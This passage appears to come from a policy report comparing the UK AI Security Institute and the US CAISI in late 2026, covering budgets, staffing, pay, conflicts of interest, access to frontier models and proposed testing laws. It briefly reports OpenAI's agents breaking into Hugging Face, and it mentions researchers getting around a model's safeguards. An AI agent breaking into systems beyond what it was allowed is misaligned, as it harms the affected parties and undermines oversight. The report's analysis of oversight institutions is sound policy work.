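The letter's evidence has limits, several of which the directors acknowledged. Much of the data came from developers' own assessments, which the institute cannot fully check. Six days' worth of agent work may also yield less than six days' worth of useful research, since some of it may fail or need correcting. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could AI systems' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. The directors described their conclusions as a judgement about what might happen and did not claim to know when, or by how much,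 development would speed up.

### What Burnham did with it

The next day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of House of Commons committee chairs that questions the prime minister several times a year. He quoted the letter and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also said he wanted the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the UK's presidency in 2027. That evening he sent the Liaison Committee his own two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

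He proposed four principles for the compact. People should be able to control AI systems and notice when they go wrong. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should be used for public benefit and kept away from people who would misuse it. Governments could not apply the first three principles without people who understand AI systems. The institute is due to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Inc. Russia reports that the planned standards are voluntary and cover the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

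Prime ministers rarely act on scientific advice so quickly, but the letter was probably not the only reason for Burnham's announcements. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. A cyber attack had also disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. The institute had been briefing him in person too, so the letter may have contained advice he had already accepted.

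Burnham also offered other countries the institute's "capabilities and expertise" and offered AI companies independent evaluation. The Prime Minister's Office did not name any countries or say who would pay for the work. Some sharing was already happening. In 2026 the institute extended its partnership with Australia's AI safety institute, and the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI. In June the institute published parts of the software it uses for evaluations.

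The institute can share software at little cost, but its hundred or so technical staff cannot test every new model for the UK and also advise dozens of governments. Test results may also be difficult to share, because developers provide unreleased models in confidence. The offer could still strengthen the institute politically, since a future prime minister who wanted to close it would have to explain the decision to other governments that relied on it.

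### Criticisms and replies

The day before Healey announced the extra money, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. She wrote that it kept the UK in touch with the United States and China as they developed more powerful agents, but that its position was delicate. The institute needs developers' trust to see their models, while a growing number of politicians want somebody to police those developers.

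One criticism is that the institute exists only because ministers want it to. It has no statute of its own, and Burnham was able to move it to another department within days of taking office. The reply is that this flexibility has so far helped the institute, since the move brought it closer to the prime minister. But an unhelpful prime minister could use the same freedom to move it somewhere obscure or merge it with the AI Taskforce.

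The institute's accountability to Parliament is also weak. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The summer recess and the break-up of DSIT may explain some of the delay. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle promised in 2025 to keep both Houses informed about the institute's work, but that promise lasts only as long as his successors honour it. He had left the post of technology secretary by April 2026, and Burnham abolished the post in July, according to IT Pro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*.

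The institute's dependence on developers' goodwill became a political issue in September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The White House reportedly intervened later that month, and a senior US official explained the intervention by saying "they're American companies", according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

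Some critics want to replace developers' goodwill with legal duties. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told IT Pro for *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the UK should not need developers' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of doing business there. The LabourList article went further, proposing to make the institute the regulator because it already has the expertise. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a House of Commons committee asked the government in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

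A legal duty would help most when a developer is simply reluctant, and less when the developer's own government has told it to wait. Making the institute a regulator might also make companies less candid, because the people who help a company fix a weakness could also punish it for having one. The National Transportation Safety Board avoids part of this problem because it has powers to gather evidence but leaves penalties to others.

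### The two institutes compared

The table gives each institute's position at the end of November 2026.

| Test | UK institute | US institute | In the better position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Kept, by decision of ministers | Kept, by decision of the executive branch | Neither |
| Mandate | Kept: bias dropped, criminal misuse added | Mostly kept: three other agencies lead the classified cyber tests | UK |
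| Money | Probably met: £66m a year, with £120m more over an unknown period | Not met: $10m for tasks that IFP costs at $84m | UK |
| Staff | Kept: over 100 technical staff, though Leung left her full-time post | Partly kept: numbers unconfirmed | UK |
| Leadership | Mostly kept: two directors in post, but no known clash with ministers | Weak: no permanent director since July | UK |
| Access | Partly kept: 17 days without access in the autumn | Kept: voluntary agreements with five developers | US |
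| Freedom to publish | Mostly kept: results on American and Chinese models | Mostly lost: guidance and some tests of Chinese models | UK |
| Use | Mostly kept: prime minister and other ministers act on findings, but no binding rule on developers | Partly kept: other agencies work with it, but it was left out of Gold Eagle | UK |

The gap is widest in funding. The US institute has about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, and the US economy is roughly eight times as large, so the United States spends around a sixtieth as much on its institute relative to GDP. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two governments because it leaves out whatever the National Security Agency and the Energy Department's laboratories spend on similar work.

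The UK's marks for leadership and publication are tentative, because the institute has not had a public dispute like the one over battery additives at the Bureau of Standards. Its most alarming findings have concerned American companies, and its November letter, which Burnham decided to publish, supported a policy he wanted to pursue. Nobody knows what would happen if staff found that an AI system the government had just bought for hospitals was unsafe.

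### Why the UK institute is in better condition

Cross-party support is one possible explanation. A Conservative government created the institute, Labour expanded it, and the Liberal Democrat leader complained when it could not access a model. This support helps explain why the institute is still open, but the US institute also survived a change of party and has supporters in both parties. A letter from Republican senator Ted Budd did not end the US institute's pause in publishing, so support among legislators does not seem to be enough when the executive branch wants something different.

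The UK institute's history fits the idea that support from prime ministers matters. Sunak founded the institute, Starmer made its chief technology officer his AI adviser, and Burnham brought it into his own part of government. The American institute's history also suggests that the White House's attitude matters, because that institute gained work from Trump's Action Plan and officials later took away its freedom to publish. But British prime ministers and the main parties have supported the UK institute at the same time, so its history cannot show whose support matters more. Telling them apart would require a prime minister who lost interest while the parties remained supportive, or the reverse.

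Money explains some of the difference. The UK taskforce had £100 million before it had published anything, so its budget began as a political choice rather than a reward for results. The money paid for staff and tests, which produced findings that ministers used, and this probably made later increases easier to justify. But a small budget could not have caused the American pause in publication or the removal of Collin Burns within days of his selection. Officials could still tell the US institute not to publish even if Congress gave it $84 million.

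The last explanation is that the UK has few frontier developers of its own to protect. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company, and most of the models the institute tests come from the United States or China. British ministers can therefore publish an unflattering result without harming a major British company. American officials have more domestic developers to protect, which may be why the findings that appeared during the publication pause concerned Chinese models.

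This explanation also accounts for the UK's one clear disadvantage, since a country without leading developers has to ask for access to other countries' models. But it cannot be sufficient. The US already had leading developers in 2024, when its institute published joint tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so the change of administration must have mattered too. Lacking a domestic industry also doesn't guarantee a strong institute. Most other members of the international network have no leading developer either, yet the AI Security Institute describes its team as the largest in any government. The UK is now investing in its own AI companies, including another £140 million in the October Budget for its Sovereign AI Unit. If one of them builds a frontier model, the institute will have to decide whether to publish results that could damage a company the government has funded.

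## Recruiting and keeping technical staff

The UK institute's larger budget matters mainly because it pays for staff, the part of technical capacity that a government loses fastest. An expert can leave within weeks, whereas an institute's legal basis lasts until someone changes it.

Evaluators who leave are hard to replace because much of what they know is unwritten. They can publish their software and log every test, but a new colleague still has to learn by practice how to tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because its scaffold was badly built. The remaining staff can't rely on old tests for long, because the tests soon become too easy for new models. The people who can write harder ones can earn far more at the companies whose models they examine.

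### A simple staffing model

A short calculation shows how quickly a team can shrink. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, not data from any institute. Next year's staff are the people who stay plus the people who join:

next year's staff = (1 − departure rate) × this year's staff + hires

Suppose an institute has 100 experts and 30% of them leave each year, so it must hire 30 a year to stay the same size. A new government then freezes hiring for two years. The table shows what happens to the institute during the freeze and at two rates of hiring afterwards.

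| Point in time | Staff, with 40 hires a year after the freeze | Staff, with 30 hires a year after the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze | 100 | 100 |
| After one year of freeze | 70 | 70 |
| After two years of freeze | 49 | 49 |
| One year later | 74 | 64 |
| Two years later | 92 | 75 |
| Three years later | 104 | 83 |

At 40 hires a year, the institute takes about three years to recover from a two-year freeze. If it hires only its usual 30 a year, it still has only 91 experts after five years, because the gap shrinks by just 30% a year.

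If 15% of staff left each year instead of 30%, the same freeze would leave 72 experts, and hiring 40 more would bring the institute back to 101 within a year. With 30% leaving, it would need to hire 66 that year to get back to 100.

The model counts all experts equally, so it overstates the recovery. Before the freeze, about 34 of the 100 experts would have worked there for at least three years, compared with only 17 when the total reaches 104. The model also doesn't account for who leaves. People with the best outside offers may go first, and a departing team leader may take colleagues along. That leaves fewer people to interview candidates and train new hires.

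Averages also hide staffing gaps in a small institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the UK institute's staff in July 2026 at more than three times the US institute's. If that comparison counts technical staff, the US institute has roughly 30, or about five on each of its six teams. With teams that small, two resignations in the same month could stop its work on chemical and biological risks.

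The UK institute can absorb such losses more easily, but it has lost several senior people. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a founding member, left the civil service nine months after the institute opened, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Jade Leung no longer works there full-time. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist, but its careers page now lists him as its former chief scientist. The directors' letter to Burnham came out two months after Leung stepped back, so the institute can work without her. The effect on its research of losing a chief scientist may take longer to appear.

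### Pay and the competition

The UK's AI Security Institute pays most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its *Expression of Interest*, an advert from August 2026. It can do so because these posts fall outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff. At the top level, £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is a "technical allowance". The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into the employee's pension, but nothing on the allowance.

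The top figure has not risen since April 2025, when an advert reposted as JobLeads' *Research Engineer- Control Team* offered the same £145,000. Between the two adverts, the base salary rose by £5,835 and the allowance fell by the same amount. The best-paid staff therefore gained only a larger pension contribution, worth about £1,700 a year at the 2026 rate, while inflation reduced the value of their salary.

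American pay is similar. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a salary of $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI research scientist at the US institute. The UK maximum is about $193,000 at $1.33 to the pound.

AI laboratories can pay far more than the government. AI researchers with competing offers have secured packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Mint's *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*. A $100 million package would cover the top salary in NIST's advert for over 500 years. Very few people get such offers, and a typical tester gives up less by working for the government. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

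Governments therefore have to offer something other than money. Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the UK institute, and his *Why I joined AISI* describes coordination as important and under-resourced. The institute also offers recruits access to unreleased models, freedom from product deadlines and opportunities to publish. Researchers build careers on published work, so the pause in the US institute's public reports may have made recruiting harder there.

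Laboratories can also appeal to principle when they recruit. In early 2026, after OpenAI agreed to deploy its models in the Pentagon's classified systems, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior hardware engineer, resigned over the contract. Max Schwarzer, a vice-president of research, left OpenAI for Anthropic and praised its values. Mint describes the two departures as a reminder that the most sought-after researchers often put values before money. That is encouraging for government recruiters, but Schwarzer moved to another laboratory, and a government institute that appeals to people's sense of duty has to compete with a company that does the same and pays more.

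### How the two institutes hire

Applicants for technical jobs at the UK's AI Security Institute submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, according to the institute's *Careers* page. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. It also takes people on secondment, which means they work there temporarily while another organisation remains their employer.

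Security rules narrow this pool of candidates. Some posts need a clearance that usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or ten years for the highest level. A researcher moving from California could join the institute but might have to wait years to work on its most sensitive projects.

The US institute employs only American citizens and expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. But it can skip parts of the normal federal hiring process by using direct-hire authority, which is for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Applicants for NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* post, for example, need a two-page résumé and at least a year of specialised experience. NIST does not rank the qualified applicants or apply the usual preference for military veterans.

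The job is less secure than a permanent post. NIST may extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition. It may also require a one-year trial period, after which the employee loses the job unless the government certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Under a conventional probation, the employee stays unless managers act to dismiss them. Because this rule makes dismissal the default, an administration could shrink the institute by not issuing certifications.

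Other NIST posts are also temporary. In May 2026 NIST advertised a two-year post in laboratory biology, extendable to four years, at $85,447 to $133,142. NIST has also sought a researcher for its AI technology group, a separate part of the agency, at $80,000 on a renewable one-year term without federal employee status. Short terms bring in people who would not commit to a government career, and they let an institute replace outdated skills. Kratsios favours such "tours of duty" for AI testers. But if everyone stays for two years, half the staff leave each year, a higher departure rate than the one used in the model.

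In March 2026, the US institute was still looking for software engineers, cyber specialists and biologists, whom it would take as employees or guest researchers, or through nonprofit organisations, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. By 30 September, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* page listed all six teams as not hiring.

That date was the last day of the government's financial year, so NIST may have been waiting for new money. But Congress had kept the institute's annual funding flat for three years, according to FedScoop, which left little room for growth. One team still accepted fellows through a National Academies programme. If the pause lasted two years and 30% of staff left each year, a team of 30 would shrink to about 15.

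### Technical staff in the rest of government

An institute's findings are more useful when other departments employ people who can understand them. In a 2023 executive order, Biden told agencies to recruit AI specialists quickly. After Trump returned to office, his administration cut the federal workforce by dismissing some staff and paying others to leave. It also closed 18F, a team of technologists in the General Services Administration that helped other agencies build software.

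In February 2025, WIRED reported that the administration's dismissals of probationary and short-term workers included Presidential Innovation Fellows, experienced technologists whom the government recruits for one-year terms (cited in FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*). Recent recruits are easier to dismiss because they have fewer legal protections. In a new field such as AI, many of a government's specialists are recent recruits, so cuts made without regard to people's jobs can still remove many AI specialists.

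By June 2026 the government had lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles since Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. Most IT staff do not test AI models, so this figure is a better measure of lost general technical skill than of lost AI expertise.

By then the same administration was trying to hire technologists. In April 2026 it appointed 17 new innovation fellows, including two at NIST and three at CISA, the cybersecurity agency. Its largest scheme is the US Tech Force. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, launched it in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 people early in their careers for two-year terms.

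The first recruits took months to arrive. By April 2026 OPM had sent agencies the names of more than 700 candidates it had vetted, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. In May it reported about 200 hires, of whom around 10 had started work. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reported that about 500 had started by mid-November. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said the programme was going "really well", though FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) pointed out that it was only halfway to its first target.

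Going from 10 to 500 in six months is fast for a government, but 500 is only about 3% of the number of IT staff who had left by June. If every recruit left after two years, OPM would need 500 new ones each year to maintain a force of 1,000. Some will probably stay, and a few may become good evaluators. They will need experienced colleagues to learn from, but OPM has concentrated on the young. In August it told agencies that at least 33% of their external hires should be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

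In November 2026 Vince Fong, a Republican congressman from California, proposed the BRIDGE AI Act. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill would have CISA run a pilot programme to bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, federally funded research centres, universities and companies. This could give the agency up-to-date knowledge faster than training its own staff, though a pilot is unlikely to make up for losing a third of its workforce.

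The bill also has little time left, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Fong would then have to reintroduce the bill as a member of the minority, although hiring cyber specialists is not an obviously partisan cause.

British experience suggests that funding alone is not enough to fill technical posts. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a government unit, spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025. It had 46 employees that June instead of the promised 70, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025). Its parent department blamed delays in recruitment. The AI Security Institute, part of the same department, recruited over 100 technical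 staff. Its special pay scale may have helped, and its early access to frontier models probably did too.

Departments may also lack permission to employ the people they can afford. In *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, Mian (2026), the technology department's most senior official, told a parliamentary committee that the Treasury and the Cabinet Office would have to help replace digital contractors with permanent staff, for example by exempting early-career schemes from limits on staff numbers. Contractors may do good work, but they take much of what they learn with them when their contracts end.

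### Divided loyalties

A tester who used to work for a developer may be inclined to trust it, and one who hopes to work there next has a reason not to offend it. Both institutes have hired senior people from AI labs. Leung, Irving and Paul Christiano had all worked at OpenAI. In July 2026, Transformer described Christiano as the US institute's head of AI safety.

People also move from government to the laboratories, though the evidence is mostly individual cases and concerns politicians and advisers more than testers. Former prime minister Rishi Sunak has taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft, and former chancellor George Osborne works for OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

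Clifford's case shows how hard such a conflict can be to manage. He had helped to build the taskforce that became the UK institute, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, and planned to keep his post at ARIA, which was an Anthropic customer. Officials had reviewed the arrangement and accepted it on condition that he stay out of any ARIA business where a conflict could arise.

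Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called Clifford's holding roles at both Anthropic and ARIA a clear conflict of interest. Five days after joining Anthropic, Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper. The officials had asked only whether he could keep out of particular decisions, but the politicians also cared whether the public would trust the agency.

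The campaigner Tom Brake warned that an official who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company may weaken the government's position when it later argues for caution. The concern also applies to testers, since a former tester might know which dangerous abilities the government's tests tend to miss. A developer could use that knowledge to make its model safer, or only to pass the tests.

Conflict-of-interest rules deal with part of the problem. According to the US institute's job advert, a new employee must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after. This can reveal that an employee owns shares in a developer, but not that they hope to work there. An institute can also keep staff from testing their former employer's models, though this leaves a small team short of testers. If two of five cyber testers came from Anthropic, only three could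 test its models.

Loans of staff create a sharper conflict of interest, because the employee expects to go back. Tech Force plans to borrow managers while they are on unpaid leave from their companies. By June 2026 it had 37 partner companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. Some of these companies will also help Tech Force members find private-sector jobs after their terms. The conflict would be much more serious for a borrowed manager judging their own employer's AI model than for one fixing a benefits website, where it matters little.

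Supporters of hiring from AI companies reply that no other pool of experts exists. That is nearly true of some skills, such as working out how a frontier model's training affects its behaviour, because only a few companies train such models. It is much less true of others. Adam Beaumont, the UK institute's interim director in June 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Universities and national laboratories employ many chemists and biologists, so an institute could hire most of its specialists in weapons risks from outside the AI companies.

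A ban on former AI lab staff would rule out well-qualified candidates such as Collin Burns. Good test methods offer some protection against bias without a ban. A tester who wanted to favour a former employer would struggle to falsify a score on a fixed set of tasks, especially if another institute repeated the test. The tester could more easily give up early on breaking a safeguard or soften the summary for ministers. A colleague with no ties to the developer should check those decisions, but a team of five may not have one with the right skills.

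## Access to models and legal powers

An institute could solve its staffing problems and still have no unreleased models to test, because no US or UK law requires developers to show them to the government. The UK institute's testers kept their skills during their 17 days without access in autumn 2026, but ministers got little benefit from those skills. How much access matters depends on what testers can see, when they see it, who can refuse, and what happens after a bad result.

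### Access by agreement

In August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements provide for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding.

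These agreements have nonetheless outlasted the reporting duty in Biden's executive order, which was in force when the institute signed them. The duty ended after less than 15 months, while the agreements were still in place in November 2026, after 27 months. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements* reported that the institute renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration. This didn't require repealing anything, which probably helped the agreements survive.

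NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in similar terms. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed under these agreements.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. The May agreements brought in more companies, but Meta was not among the five the Commerce Department named. If a test goes badly, staff can warn the developer and other agencies, but they cannot delay the release.

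The UK institute relies on similar memoranda. Its early access to Claude Mythos Preview, for example, let ministers cite its findings in a warning to businesses eight days after Anthropic announced the model.

A legal right to access the same model would not necessarily have produced better tests. Testers can draw out a model's full ability more easily when its developer explains how the model works and helps fix technical problems. A company that cooperates only because the law requires it might hand over the model and offer no help.

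But a British minister who relies on goodwill needs it from both the developer and the White House. The developer may refuse on its own, or the White House may ask it to refuse, as it reportedly did that autumn. Better relations with Anthropic or OpenAI would not prevent such a request.

### The June 2026 order

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created another voluntary route for government access to models, under the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the cybersecurity agency. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a threshold based on classified tests of cyber ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing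 it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The government therefore has at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days before public release. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases. Thirty days should be enough to run existing tests, but it may be too short to write new ones for an unexpected ability.

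The order also states that its section on testing does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers could decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and that the review could be too short to identify risks. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could become targets for attackers.

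The Ethical Tech Project (2026), an American nonprofit, proposed five questions for judging the review process: which models it covers, how long it can last, who gets access, what developers can do if they disagree, and what the public will learn.

The order answers only some of these questions. Access lasts up to 30 days, and a developer can release its model afterwards because it never needed permission. The order gives developers no right of appeal, though a developer that disagrees can withdraw. It doesn't explain how officials will choose between possible partners, and the threshold for covered models is part of a classified process.

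The public may learn nothing from the tests, because neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. People know that the government reviewed OpenAI's Astra model because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, mentioned it and called the process "productive", but they do not know what the reviewers found.

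### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand information from providers, the companies that put models on the market, and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

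A provider that breaks the rules or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. It could afford to pay that, so the power to restrict sales may worry it more.

The Commission sent its first binding requests for information in late August. Such requests can reveal tests that a developer has run but not published. But the AI Office's legal right of access would be of little use without people who can notice what is missing from the answers and check the rest against the model.

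The European Commission has limited control over timing because the EU AI Act lets providers release a model without its approval. By the time the Commission has evaluated a model and ordered a change, millions of people may already be using it. If the model is open-weight, the provider cannot recall downloaded copies.

The act also mainly covers models that companies offer in the EU. A developer could delay a European release to avoid scrutiny, or keep its strongest model for its own researchers. No European law can guarantee access to a model that exists only on servers in California. The Commission still has more influence than the UK would have with the same powers, because losing the EU market would cost a developer more.

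### Compulsory review in American bills

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or substantially modified versions of them. The NSA would also receive information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. Its staff would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

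The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the NSA missed its deadline. Release by default, which The Ethical Tech Project also favours, protects companies from officials who delay indefinitely. It also means that an NSA without enough testers would have to let models through unexamined.

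Suppose five developers each submit six new or substantially modified models a year to the NSA, and each review occupies one team for 30 days. A team could complete about 12 reviews a year, so the NSA would need three teams for the 30 submissions. It would need more if several developers released models in the same month, as competitors often do. The NSA would also have to hire or borrow chemists and biologists, because its specialities are intelligence and cybersecurity.

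The table compares the bill with the existing arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the government sees | When | Who may refuse | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes' agreements | Models, sometimes without safeguards | Before and after release | The developer | The developer decides |
| US order of June 2026 | Models that pass a classified threshold for cyber ability | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The developer | The order sets no penalty or required change |
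| EU AI Act | Documents and models | No approval needed before release | Nobody, without risking a fine | The Commission can require changes or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| American AI Security Act (proposed) | Models, training information, safety tests and deployment plans | Before release, for 30 days plus a possible 30 more | Nobody | The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before release |

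Other bills would assign testing to different bodies. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing at the Energy Department for developers above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead the testing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The US institute is part of NIST, so it would be well placed under Warner's plan. The other two bills could make testing compulsory without giving the institute a major role.

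The bills also define the models they cover differently. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's computing threshold, a developer would know in advance whether it had to submit a model, but better training methods would make the threshold outdated. A bill from Sen. Warner's office (2026) instead covers any model that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could modify to do so. That definition should last longer, but it depends more on technical staff, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it.

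None of these bills had become law by late November. The law firm Crowell & Moring expected bipartisan interest in the safety of frontier models to continue in the new Congress. But it was unsure of the scope and timing of any law, because one party will control Congress and the other the White House.

### When governments have changed a release

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could interrupt a release without any of these bills. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence.

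Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all of them.

Just Security identified a 2018 export control law as the most likely legal basis. The law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence, and officials had regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* described the Anthropic case as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Trump's order from ten days earlier had ruled out compulsory licensing under its section on testing but did not limit other laws.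 American developers who cooperate voluntarily therefore do so knowing that officials can stop a product with a letter.

Anthropic considered the action disproportionate. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), tests showed that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but another laboratory could check it by repeating the comparison.

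Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. According to Anthropic, the US institute judged the safeguards strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had suspended it.

The institute's work therefore probably helped to end the restriction. It is unclear whether the institute's staff had examined Amazon's report before Lutnick sent his letter. If Anthropic's comparison was right, testers could have found within days that older models posed the same problem, and Lutnick might have chosen a narrower response. Strong legal powers make technical staff more valuable, because an official who can stop a product used by hundreds of millions of people needs to know whether the danger is new.

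The dispute may also have improved the government's access. Anthropic promised earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, computing power for government tests, and staff to work alongside the testers. Lutnick said in a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* that the company had also agreed to report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases. Anthropic might have made some of these promises anyway, since it had already spent weeks helping the government develop the approach in the June order.

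OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a formal order, and limited the model to a small group of approved partners. The White House made the request because of the model's advanced capabilities, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers". Without a published test result, outsiders cannot tell whether government testers had found a specific danger.

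The UK has no comparable public case. Anthropic initially limited Mythos to selected partners, but no public evidence shows that the UK institute's results led to that decision. Developers may have delayed or changed other models after confidential tests, so public cases probably understate the institutes' influence.

### The objection that testing delays regulation

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, became associated with the objection that testing AI models without legal powers can reassure the public and delay regulation. A minister can point to an expert testing institute when asked who is checking the models, even though the testing institute cannot stop anyone from releasing one. Developers may also prefer voluntary tests to a law and cooperate just enough to make the law seem unnecessary.

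Some later events fit this objection. The British government had still not introduced its promised bill on powerful AI models by December 2025, although its institute kept growing. In September 2026 leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. The accord has no penalties and does not require the companies to publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

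Supporters of early testing reply that legislators need evidence before they can write a good law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a marked change in American policy debates after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, but Trump signed his order on testing eight weeks after the announcement.

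This supports the reply only in part, because the news came from a developer and the resulting order was voluntary. The UK institute's tests still gave legislators a reason to believe claims they might otherwise have dismissed as advertising. Lawmakers then pressed harder for compulsory testing and incident reports after OpenAI's agents accidentally broke into Hugging Face in July, according to *House AI Kill Switch Bill Unveiled*, from Rep. Lieu's office.

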